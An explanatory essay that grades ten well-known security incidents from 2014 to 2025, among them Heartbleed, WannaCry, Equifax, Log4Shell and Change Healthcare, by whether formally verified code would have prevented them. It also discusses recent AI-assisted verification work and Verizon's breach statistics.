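# Which real security incidents would provably correct code have prevented?

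## What a proof of correctness guarantees, and when an incident counts as preventable

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program satisfies a specification for every possible input. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Testing, the more common way to look for errors, covers only the inputs that someone tried, and many attacks work by sending a program an input that nobody tried. Attackers can also succeed without faulty code, by logging in with a stolen password, deceiving an employee, or finding a database that its owner left open to the internet. How much real damage proof could have prevented therefore depends on how often attackers have relied on faulty code, and on what kind of fault.

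For most of the field's history this question had little practical importance, because proofs took too much work for ordinary software. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel of only about 9,000 lines. Proving it took 20 person-years according to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and 27 according to Ammann (2026) in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI has since sharply reduced the effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Weeks later, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agents had written over three million lines of proof about the core cryptography of the messaging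 app Signal. That project took four weeks, according to a WIRED article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

### Claims that defenders could win

In 2025 Rob McHenry, then acting director of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, told a security conference that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in foundational infrastructure (CyberScoop, *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching*, 2025). Formal methods are a family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification. DARPA (2025) also stated that it already had tools able to prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all of the department's existing and future systems.

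In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* (2026), the formal methods company Galois called proving a system correct "the last patch you need". Mozilla had just used AI to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a single month. Galois found the number alarming because attackers can run similar models and need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all.

Mozilla itself was more optimistic. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," the Firefox team wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, a post from April 2026. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker has issued a fix.) The post is about using AI to find bugs, and its argument does not involve proof. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found 271 vulnerabilities, which Firefox 150 then fixed. Mozilla reasoned that a browser contains a finite number of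 defects, and that attackers willing to spend months on one bug had an advantage because human experts could find some bugs that machines could not. In Mozilla's view, a model as good as the experts removes that advantage.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pointed this out in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026), where he quoted the post with approval. His proposal is narrower than DARPA's. He expects software to divide into a secure core, such as an operating system kernel, and a large insecure edge that runs in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. Developers would keep the core small and prove it correct, but tolerate bugs at the edge. Buterin treats verification as one more step in a decades-long improvement that also includes better testing and safer programming languages, not as a cure-all.

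These predictions are hard to compare because they concern different things. McHenry predicted fewer vulnerabilities, which is not the same as fewer break-ins. Mozilla was writing about one browser with an unusually good security team, and Buterin about a core that doesn't include most of the world's software. Any of these predictions would support a decisive win for defenders in general only if the flaws that proofs can rule out cause most of the harm. Records of past incidents can test that premise, once we know what a proof would have ruled out.

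### What a proof covers: a function that copies bytes

*Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) describes proving software correct as listing what people want it to do, then using logic to show that it does those things. Such a proof guarantees only that the software does what is on the list.

Take a small function in a server. A client sends a message and states how many bytes of it the server should send back. The server has stored the message in a memory area *s*, and the function copies the requested number of bytes, *n*, into a reply area *r*:

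for each *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, set *r*[*i*] to *s*[*i*].

Suppose both areas hold 4,096 bytes and a client asks for 60,000. The function runs past the end of both, reading memory unrelated to the message and overwriting whatever lies beyond the reply. C and C++ do not prevent this. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to. For this function, it requires that whenever the loop touches position *i*, *i* is smaller than the sizes of both *s* and *r*. No one can prove this about the current code, because nothing limits *n*. If the programmer adds a line that refuses the request when *n* exceeds either size, the proof succeeds. Inside the loop, *i* is less than *n*, and *n* is now at most the size of each area, so *i* is less than both sizes.

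A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows by the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the steps, so engineers can accept a machine-written proof of a million lines that nobody has read.

The condition about *i* comes from the definition of the programming language, so it applies to a video player or a bank's ledger as much as to the server. A proof of such a condition is called a generic proof. The proofs for most of Anthropic's 123 libraries seem to be generic. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random input, into specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. Memory-safe languages such as Rust give part of the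 same protection without a separate proof, although Mozilla notes that Rust covers only certain classes of flaw.

Suppose the server reuses its memory. Alice sends a message of 3,000 bytes. Bob then sends 20 bytes, which overwrite the first 20 of Alice's, and asks for 1,000 back. The new check allows this because 1,000 is less than 4,096. Bob receives his own 20 bytes followed by 980 of Alice's. Every access stayed inside the proper area, so the generic proof is still valid even though the server leaks private data.

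To exclude the leak, someone has to specify that this server's replies contain only bytes from the message that the client has just sent. If *m* is the length of that message, the function must never copy when *n* is greater than *m*. A proof of this property is application-specific. C has no rule that distinguishes Alice's bytes from Bob's, so no tool could have supplied the property from the code alone.

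Neither proof rules out every flaw. If the server's designers chose to send replies over an unencrypted connection, anyone along the route can read them, and both theorems are still true. A proof can also allow a flaw because its specification is poorly chosen. For example, "the function copies exactly *n* bytes from *s* to *r*" is a natural description of the code, but the version that leaks Alice's data satisfies it, and a proof checker would accept the proof.

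### What has to be taken on trust

The trusted base is everything that a proof assumes to be right. For the byte-copying function, it includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the processor, and the unproved code nearby. For example, if an unproved part of the server records the length of Bob's message as 4,096 when it was 20, Bob still gets Alice's data even though the theorem about *n* and *m* holds.

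Engineers can make the trusted base smaller by proving properties of the compiled program itself, as Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, so that a compiler error can no longer undermine the result. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that such a proof still relies on mathematical models of the machine and of how Linux runs a process, and either model could be wrong. A proof can also leave out parts of a system. DeepMind's work on Signal covers code down to the machine instructions, but according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* it does not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or side channels, which are leaks through physical traces such as timing or power use.

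The specification is probably the weakest part when an AI model writes it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a tool that had to formalise a false step of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The tool declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A bad assumption can also undermine a proof about the byte-copying function. If the proof assumes that *n* is never greater than *m*, instead of requiring the program to check it, the proof becomes easy but the leak stays, because a hostile client can violate the assumption. The paper also cites a benchmark in which AI models wrote formal descriptions of real systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

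Keles wants people to name the properties that were verified instead of calling software "formally verified." The same applies to past incidents, because we can't say whether verification would have stopped an attack until we say which property we mean.

### Four grades of preventability

Incidents can be sorted by the property, if any, that would have stopped them.

| Grade | What went wrong | In the byte-copying server |
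|---|---|---|
| 1. Generic | The code broke a rule of the programming language, and a generic proof would have excluded the flaw | A client asks for 60,000 bytes from an area of 4,096 |
| 2. Application-specific | The code violated a property that a competent team would have written down beforehand | Bob receives what is left of Alice's message |
| 3. Design or specification | The code did what its makers specified, and a proof would have preserved the flaw | Replies travel unencrypted |
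| 4. Not a code matter | The software worked as intended and the attacker got in by other means | Someone logs in with Alice's stolen password |

Grades 1 and 2 are code defects, where a program does something its makers did not intend. The preventable share is the fraction of incidents, or of losses, in these two grades. Misconfiguration is an insecure setting in software that works as intended. It belongs in grade 4 if the customer chose the setting, but is better counted as a design flaw if the maker shipped the product that way.

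Each incident is graded as if the software's makers had proved the code correct before anyone installed it. An incident keeps its grade even if the victim had not applied an available patch, since proved code would not have needed the patch. Assuming proof before installation is generous, because a proved replacement for software already in use would presumably take as long to install as a patch does. At the conference where McHenry spoke, Jennifer Roberts of the US health research agency ARPA-H cited an average of 491 days between a patch's release and its installation in hospitals, CyberScoop reported.

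Most attacks also involve several steps. The first, called initial access, gets the attacker into an organisation's systems. If an employee opens a deceptive attachment that exploits a memory error in the document viewer, the attack needed both the deception and the error, so proof would have stopped it. If the attacker logged in with a stolen password and later used a bug, but could have taken the same data without it, proof would have changed little. Separately, attackers who lost one route might have taken another, and this possibility can only lower the share of incidents that count as preventable.

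### The problem of hindsight

Grade 1 is fairly objective, because the rules of the language existed before the incident. Grade 2 depends on judging what a competent team would have specified, and hindsight can easily distort that judgement. After any incident, an analyst can write a specification that forbids what the program did, and a proof of it would have excluded the attack. Even the unencrypted replies would move into grade 2, since "no reply leaves the server unencrypted" is a reasonable property to specify. If specifications written this way counted, nearly every flaw in a program or its design would be preventable, and the figure would be meaningless.

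A flaw's grade can depend on when the product was released, as an episode in cryptography that Buterin retells shows. In 1979 Michael Rabin proposed an encryption scheme with a proof that anyone able to recover messages from their encrypted form could also find the factors of a large number *n*, which was thought infeasible. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who tricks the key's owner into decrypting a few specially chosen texts can follow the steps of the proof to factor *n* and break the scheme completely. Rabin's proof was valid, but its definition of security did not cover such attacks. Cryptographers now routinely demand protection against them, so the same weakness would be a grade 3 flaw in a product of 1979 and a grade 2 flaw in one released today.

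Even when a property is easy to write down, people may not think to do so. Buterin mentions resistance to denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. He writes that this property is simple to formalise, but that Ethereum's developers grasped its importance only after painful experience.

The best evidence for grade 2 is a document older than the incident, such as a published standard or the product's own security requirements. OpenNET reports that in one of Anthropic's proofs, for example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, a public standard from 1996. DeepMind's researchers also ran their system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and the proofs failed, as they should have, according to the WIRED article in Schneier's post. This is weaker evidence than a prediction would have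 been, because the researchers already knew of the flaws. But the guarantees they were trying to prove are central to the protocol, and a competent team would very likely have listed them without knowing of the flaws.

Even competent teams make mistakes in specifications. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten errors in the specifications of real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Grade 2 is therefore best read as an upper limit, and grade 1 alone as the cautious figure.

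### Vulnerabilities, incidents and losses

Much of the available evidence comes from three public catalogues. A CVE is an entry in the public list of known software vulnerabilities. CWE is the standard classification of the weaknesses behind them. The request for 60,000 bytes, for example, would count as both an out-of-bounds read and an out-of-bounds write. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the KEV catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Each vulnerability has one entry, regardless of how many victims it had.

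Even the number of vulnerabilities depends on whether one counts candidates, confirmed bugs or published advisories. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. By late May 2026, only 88 had become published advisories.

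Counts of incidents and losses can differ from all of these. Suppose a year has 100 published vulnerabilities, 60 of them memory errors, and 50 break-ins, 10 of which exploited those memory errors and 40 of which used stolen passwords. Generic proofs would have removed 60% of the vulnerabilities but only 20% of the break-ins. If a single password theft caused $90 million of the year's $100 million in losses, the proofs would have saved at most 10% of the money. McHenry's prediction about vulnerabilities could largely come true in such a year while total losses fell only slightly.

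## Well-known attacks examined one by one

Court filings, official inquiries and companies' own accounts contain enough detail to judge whether provably correct code would have prevented ten well-known attacks from 2014 to 2025. Two exploited memory errors. Four others did not require any software to malfunction. For the remaining four, the answer depends on what the software's makers would have specified, or on whose account of the attack one believes.

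### Heartbleed and WannaCry: memory errors

The byte-copying function is a simplified version of the flaw known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL is a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. Its heartbeat feature lets either side of a connection check that the other is still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender states how long the message is, and OpenSSL did not check that figure against the message's actual length. In its advisory, OpenSSL (2014) attributed the flaw to a missing bounds check that could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory. According to CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an attacker could repeat the request as often as necessary, and the memory might contain passwords and secret keys. The attacker did not need to steal a login, deceive an employee or find a server with unusual settings.

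INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists Heartbleed's official classification as CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read. This suggests grade 1, but the fit is not exact. OpenSSL held incoming data in a reusable memory area of under 20 kilobytes. A request for 60,000 bytes caused a read past the end of this area, which a generic proof would rule out. A request for 10,000 bytes could stay inside the area and still return data left over from earlier traffic, as happened to Alice's message in the example. Only an application-specific proof would rule out that leak.

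The necessary property was already in the heartbeat standard, so identifying it does not depend on hindsight. That standard, RFC 6520, came out in February 2012, a month before the first full release of OpenSSL with the flaw. It requires recipients to discard any message whose stated length is too large. Any proof that OpenSSL followed the standard would have had to show that it did this. Heartbleed therefore belongs in grade 1, and the standard's requirement covers the part that a generic proof would miss.

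Heartbleed's damage is much harder to establish than its cause. Canada's tax agency confirmed the theft of about 900 social insurance numbers. Later in 2014, the US hospital chain Community Health Systems disclosed that intruders had taken data on 4.5 million patients. The security firm TrustedSec, citing a person close to the investigation, reported that the intruders had used Heartbleed to read login details from a network device's memory and then logged in with them. An investigator who saw only the second step would have recorded the cause as a stolen password. Some incidents that look like grade 4 may therefore have begun with a memory error.

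WannaCry exploited a memory error and caused damage on a larger scale. In May 2017 this ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It spread between Windows machines without anyone clicking on anything, using EternalBlue, an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked.

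EternalBlue exploited a mistake in how Windows's file-sharing code recorded the length of a list. After shortening the list, the code wrote the new length into only the lower half of a four-byte field and left the upper half unchanged. If the length went from 65,536 to 65,373, the field then held 130,909. A later step relied on this number and wrote past the end of a memory area. No generic proof of memory safety could have succeeded for this code, so WannaCry, which spread using EternalBlue, is a grade 1 case that doesn't require guessing what Microsoft would have specified.

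Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, and that the trusts could have protected themselves by installing the fix or managing their firewalls better. The failure to install the fix does not change the attack's grade. The health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

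### Equifax and MOVEit: text that turns into commands

Two other large thefts exploited software that followed every rule of its programming language. The credit bureau Equifax used Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites in Java, a memory-safe language. When a browser sent Struts a malformed description of an uploaded file, Struts copied the description into an error message and then evaluated any code in that message. An attacker could therefore put commands in the description, and the server would run them.

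A proof would have had to show that Struts never evaluates text from a request as an expression. A competent team would very likely have written down this requirement by 2017, because the Struts project had already published security bulletins about attackers inserting expressions into other parts of a request. The attack is a grade 2 case, and it also depended on other failures. Equifax had not applied the fix Struts released in March 2017 when the attackers entered in May. A US House committee found that the attackers then came across a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 more databases. An expired security certificate left Equifax unable to inspect the traffic. The attackers took data on about 147 million people, and Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with US authorities.

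MOVEit Transfer, a product that companies use to exchange large files, had a flaw of the same general type. Its web pages inserted text from visitors directly into database commands, so a visitor could write part of a command, which is called SQL injection. In May 2023 the criminal group Clop exploited the flaw as a zero-day. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million affected people. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost.

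The required property is that a visitor's text can supply values to a database command but never change its structure. This is one of the easiest grade 2 verdicts to defend. Programmers had known about SQL injection since the late 1990s, and in 2007 Steve Christey of MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list, included an obvious form of it among what he called unforgivable vulnerabilities. The property is also nearly the same for every program that uses a database, so a tool could check many programs for it once someone had marked which inputs come from outside.

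### Log4Shell: a feature that worked

Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep a record of events. The record often includes text from strangers, such as the name someone typed into a login form. Log4j also supported lookups, markers in the text that it replaced with values from elsewhere. In July 2013 a member of the public asked for a new kind of lookup and supplied the code for it. The lookup used JNDI, a Java facility that fetches data from directory servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, found that the volunteers running the project reviewed the code and accepted it the next day.

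Eight years later, this feature became the flaw known as Log4Shell. An attacker only had to get a line of text into the record containing a lookup that named a server the attacker controlled. Log4j then contacted that server, which could reply with a Java program that the victim's machine would run. Analysts scored the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

A generic proof would not have helped, because every step was legal Java. Whether an application-specific proof would have helped depends on the specification. The natural specification of the feature in 2013 was that Log4j replaces each lookup in a message with the value that the lookup returns. The vulnerable version did this, so it could have been proved correct with the flaw still in it. To prevent the attack, a proof would have had to show that no text in a logged message can cause the program to load or run code from elsewhere.

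It is disputable whether a competent team would have written this down. Sophos' *8 months on, US says Log4Shell will be around for a decade* calls it an "is-it-a-bug-or-is-it-a-feature case". The Cyber Safety Review Board leaned towards a bug. It called the danger "unintended functionality" and concluded that a focused review by someone with enough experience of JNDI's security implications could have found it. But the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review. The developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the problem, though an extensive audit of the code might have.

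The comparison with Struts makes the verdict look rather fragile. Both programs took text from a stranger and evaluated it while preparing a message. The main differences are that the Struts developers never meant to evaluate that text and had published warnings about similar flaws, whereas the Log4j team had deliberately allowed lookups in messages. Timing matters too, as it did for Rabin's encryption scheme. In 2016 Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed at the Black Hat security conference how attackers could use JNDI to run code. A team specifying Log4j in 2013 could reasonably have missed the danger, but one specifying a new release in 2021 had less excuse. Log4Shell best fits grade 3, judging the feature as its makers accepted it, though there is a serious case for grade 2.

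Attempting a proof could still have helped indirectly. Anyone trying to verify a logging library has to specify what it may do, including whether it may open network connections, and might have noticed the problem while writing that specification. A careful reviewer could have done the same without proving anything. A proof of the right property would also have made the repair easier. The project released the first fixed version on 10 December 2021, and by 28 December it had issued three more releases for further flaws that researchers had found.

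Most of the known harm from Log4Shell was the time defenders spent responding to it. One US government department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second. Criminals used the flaw to install ransomware and mine cryptocurrency, but the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found less exploitation overall than many experts had predicted. A library without the flaw would have saved defenders the time they spent responding, most of which a count of break-ins would leave out.

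### Capital One: several causes, each of them necessary

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the credit card applications of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from storage that Capital One rented from Amazon. The case is unusually well documented because she stood trial. In *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, Martini (2019), the FBI agent in charge of the investigation, set out the commands she used.

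The attack went through a web application firewall, a server that is supposed to filter out hostile requests to a website. Thompson scanned the internet for firewalls that would pass her commands on, and Capital One's did. The first command obtained the firewall's own temporary login credentials. The second used them to list more than 700 of the bank's storage folders. The third copied the contents of the folders that the firewall's account had permission to read. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* puts the amount copied at nearly 30 gigabytes.

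The credentials came from Amazon's metadata service, which gives each rented server information about itself, including the keys it needs to use other Amazon services. Outsiders cannot reach this service directly. According to Neto and colleagues, Thompson got round this by making the firewall send the request for her, a technique called server-side request forgery. They took this explanation from a security company and a journalist who had analysed the court records. The complaint does not use the term "server-side request forgery".

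The grade depends on why the firewall forwarded her request. Martini attributed it to a misconfiguration, as did prosecutors in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Superseding Indictment* (2021). Amazon also blamed a misconfiguration, and denied that its infrastructure had caused the breach, in a statement that appears in Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019). If they are right, the software did what its settings told it to do, and the case belongs in grade 4. A proof by the firewall's makers would have allowed for the bad setting. *Capital One breach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, instead describes a request forgery vulnerability in the firewall software, ModSecurity. That would be a code defect, and the makers of such a product could well have specified that "the firewall never forwards an outsider's request to the metadata service." Grade 4 has better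 support, since the investigators and prosecutors had access to the evidence, but the public documents do not rule out grade 2.

The breach also required failures other than forwarding the request. The metadata service at the time gave credentials in response to any simple request from the server. Amazon later added a version that makes the caller obtain a token first. The firewall's account could also read the bank's customer files, which a firewall has no obvious need to do. Neto and colleagues concluded that Capital One had not applied the principle of least privilege, under which each account gets only the access its job requires. The data was encrypted, but the bank said that the unauthorised access had also enabled the intruder to decrypt it.

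The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Thompson* (2025), an appeal ruling on Thompson's sentence, records that she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. She copied data "if the credentials permitted", so tight permissions probably protected some of the others. The ruling does not attribute the whole difference to permissions, though, and some of those organisations may have had nothing that interested her.

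These overlapping causes complicate any estimate of what a remedy would prevent. Suppose a breach needs three failures: a server that forwards requests, a service that gives out credentials too easily, and an account with too much access. Correcting any one of them prevents the whole loss. If the loss is $150 million, advocates of verified server code, safer service design, and tighter permissions can each claim that their remedy would have saved the full amount, for a total of $450 million. Dividing the credit equally, at $50 million each, would understate what any one remedy saves when adopted alone.

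The preventable share uses the undivided figure, which counts an incident in full for every remedy that would have stopped it. The shares for different remedies can therefore add up to far more than 100%. If second factors would have stopped 60% of incidents, proof could still have stopped more than 40%. Even where proof would have worked, another remedy may have been much easier. At Capital One, someone could have removed the firewall's access to customer files without changing any software. Automated provers can also check such permission settings, but that kind of proof is about how Capital One set up access, not whether the firewall's code was correct.

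Early estimates put the cost to Capital One at $100 million to $150 million, according to Finextra's *Capital One suspect indicted*. The bank later paid an $80 million regulatory fine and agreed to a $190 million settlement with customers. The court also ordered Thompson to pay $40.7 million in restitution and kept that order in place at her resentencing, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*.

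### Change Healthcare: a stolen password and no second factor

Change Healthcare processes about half of all medical claims in the United States. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told a House subcommittee how criminals had entered Change's systems (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). On 12 February 2024, they used stolen credentials to log in to a Citrix portal, which gives employees remote access to their desktops. The portal did not require a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The intruders moved through the network, copied data, and nine days later released ransomware that locked Change out of its systems.

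The State of Nebraska, which is suing the companies, alleges that someone posted a low-level employee's username and password in a Telegram chat the day before the break-in, and that the hacker then created administrator accounts. It also alleges that Change's staff reused passwords widely, that the company stored some in plain text, and that many users had more access than they needed. The Lancaster County District Court's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises these claims, which the judge accepted as true only for the purpose of deciding whether the case could go ahead.

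The portal let in someone who presented a valid username and password, as its makers intended, so the login would have worked even if they had proved every line of code correct. A suitable security property would be that nobody logs in remotely without a second factor, and Nebraska alleges that UnitedHealth's policy already required one on all such systems. But this property depended on how the company set up its portals, so a proof about Citrix's code could not have established it. A check of the company's settings would have revealed the missing second factor.

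The court's order does not establish whether the intruders also exploited a software flaw once inside. Even if they did, the alleged password reuse and excessive access would probably have given them other routes to the same data. Change Healthcare is therefore a grade 4 case, though the later steps are slightly less certain than the first.

UnitedHealth put the total impact of the Change Healthcare attack in 2024 at $3.09 billion, including $2.2 billion for the direct response, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data* gives the company's final count of people affected as about 192.7 million. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* lists 663 large breaches that health organisations reported to the department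 for 2024, affecting about 242.9 million people in total. The Change breach accounted for nearly four-fifths of those people, so if proof had prevented all the other 662 breaches, the total would have fallen by only about a fifth.

### Colonial Pipeline and Salesforce: other attacks through valid access

The shutdown of Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 began in nearly the same way. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that the attackers had logged in through an old remote-access account that had a password but no second factor. Colonial closed its pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, for several days. It paid a ransom worth about $4.4 million, and the US government later recovered roughly half. No one has identified a code defect that the attackers needed, so this incident is also grade 4.

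A second factor would probably have stopped the attackers at Colonial and Change, but it offered little protection against a series of thefts in 2025 from companies that keep customer records in Salesforce, an online service. Callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a new application for their company's Salesforce account. The application, often a modified copy of Salesforce's data-export tool, then let the callers download the records. Google's threat researchers described the method in June 2025, and Google later disclosed that one of its own Salesforce systems was among the targets.

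Salesforce maintained that its platform had no vulnerability, and according to the published accounts this is correct. Real employees had permission to approve applications, and the software carried out their instructions. The thefts therefore belong in grade 4. One could argue for grade 3, because Salesforce chose to let ordinary employees approve an application that no administrator had installed, which it restricted in September 2025. Under either grade, proving the original code correct would not have prevented the thefts. There is no reliable total for the losses.

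### SolarWinds: code that changed after its makers wrote it

The SolarWinds attack raises a different difficulty, because the malicious code was not the company's own. SolarWinds makes Orion, which monitors computer networks. Spies whom the US government identified as working for Russian intelligence got into the system that builds Orion from its source code. They planted a tool that replaced one source file during the build and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and distributed it as an ordinary update in 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the spies then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

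A proof about the source code that SolarWinds's programmers wrote would have remained valid during the attack, but customers received a different program. Thieves exploited the same kind of gap between written and delivered code in 2025, when they altered the web software used by the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. SolarWinds's customers could have detected the tampering by checking a proof about the finished program themselves before installing the update, provided that the specification forbade what the spies added, for instance by listing every address that Orion may contact. They would also have needed to get the specification from somewhere the intruders did not control, or the intruders could have changed it along with the program.

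SolarWinds had no obvious reason to write such a specification before 2020. Under the usual assumption that makers prove their own code, the attack would still have happened, so it belongs in grade 4. The full cost is unknown. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, but its customers bore most of the expense because they had to search their networks for intruders.

### The verdicts

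| Incident | How the attackers got in | Property that a proof would have needed | Would the makers have written it beforehand? | Known cost or scale | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed (2014) | Request that overstated its length | Reads stay in bounds; replies contain only the sender's message | Not needed for the first; the second was in the standard | No reliable total | 1 |
| WannaCry (2017) | Memory error in Windows file sharing | Writes stay in bounds | Not needed | £92 million for the NHS alone | 1 |
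| Equifax (2017) | Commands hidden in a web request | Request text is never evaluated | Very likely | Settlement of at least $575 million | 2 |
| Capital One (2019) | Firewall that forwarded an outsider's request | No forwarding to the metadata service | Possibly, but a setting may have been at fault | $100–150 million in early estimates | 4, possibly 2 |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Tampered software update | Finished program contacts only listed addresses | Unlikely | About 100 companies and nine agencies | 4 |
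| Colonial Pipeline (2021) | Password for an old account | None in the code | – | $4.4 million ransom, partly recovered; several days' closure | 4 |
| Log4Shell (2021) | Lookup in a logged message | Logged text never causes code to run | Disputed | 33,000 hours at one US department | 3, possibly 2 |
| MOVEit (2023) | SQL injection | Visitors' text never changes a database command | Yes | More than 2,700 organisations | 2 |
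| Change Healthcare (2024) | Stolen password, no second factor | None in the code | – | $3.09 billion in 2024 | 4 |
| Salesforce customers (2025) | Deceptive phone calls | None in the code as designed | – | No reliable total | 4 |

By these verdicts, proof would have prevented four of the ten attacks. The number falls to two if only grade 1 counts, and rises to six if both doubtful cases count as prevented. These figures don't estimate the share of all security incidents that proof would have prevented, because the ten attacks are not a fair sample.

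The attacks in this section were chosen because they are famous, and an attack can become famous for reasons that have little to do with how common its cause is. A flaw in widely used software threatens many organisations at once, and often gets a name and weeks of press coverage before anyone knows how much harm it has done, as happened with Heartbleed and Log4Shell. A stolen password usually affects a single organisation and attracts attention only when that organisation is as large as Change Healthcare. This selection therefore probably makes code defects look more common than they are. There is also some bias in the other direction, because spies who successfully use an unknown flaw may never be noticed.

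Most public accounts also give too little detail to grade. Neto and colleagues chose Capital One partly because most reports of data thefts in 2018 and 2019 lacked technical detail, and they quote Salane's earlier observation that the parties to a breach rarely disclose more than the law requires. Even for Log4Shell, an inquiry that consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals found no authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited the flaw, and many organisations did not collect the information. The available accounts often come from companies with a financial interest in what gets blamed. Amazon had reason to blame a customer's settings, and a customer facing lawsuits has reason to blame a supplier's code.

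## How attackers got in, according to breach investigations

Companies that investigate break-ins record how each one began, which gives a broader sample than a list of famous attacks. In two of the best-known collections for 2025, exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, at just under a third of cases. These figures don't measure how many break-ins provably correct code would have prevented, because some of the vulnerabilities were design flaws that a proof would have left in place, and some break-ins recorded under other headings also depended on faulty code.

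### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

The telecoms company Verizon gathers records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurance brokers, and converts them to a common format. The summary of its latest report, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), counts more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries. The full text, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), gives the period covered as November 2024 to October 2025. A breach here means someone unauthorised definitely obtained data, so an attack that only knocks a website offline does not count.

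Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of the breaches on Verizon's chart of initial access, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing, or sending deceptive messages and waiting for someone to respond, accounted for 16%. Credential abuse, mostly logging in with stolen passwords, accounted for 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker talks to the victim directly, often by phone, and uses an invented story to win their trust. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that stolen credentials were not the most common way in.

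The 31% is a share of the 19,905 breaches in the chart, which leaves out those caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their access, such as emailing a file to the wrong person. Provably correct code would have prevented few of these, so they belong in the total when we estimate how many breaches it could have stopped. Verizon analysed 22,624 breaches altogether, and exploited vulnerabilities started about 6,170 of them (31% of 19,905), or about 27%. This assumes that none of the 2,719 breaches missing from the chart began with an exploit, which is reasonable because errors and misuse account for roughly 2,500 of them.

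Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but three of those nine percentage points come from a change in the categories. Verizon added pretexting to the chart in this edition, and some breaches that would previously have counted as credential abuse moved there. Under the old categories, the figure would have been 16%. Orlando (2026) points out in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026* that phishing and credential abuse would then add up to 32%, one point more than exploited vulnerabilities. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against attacks on logins, but the arithmetic is correct. Orlando also notes that the chart's four categories add up to only 66%. The chart doesn't show how the remaining third of breaches began.

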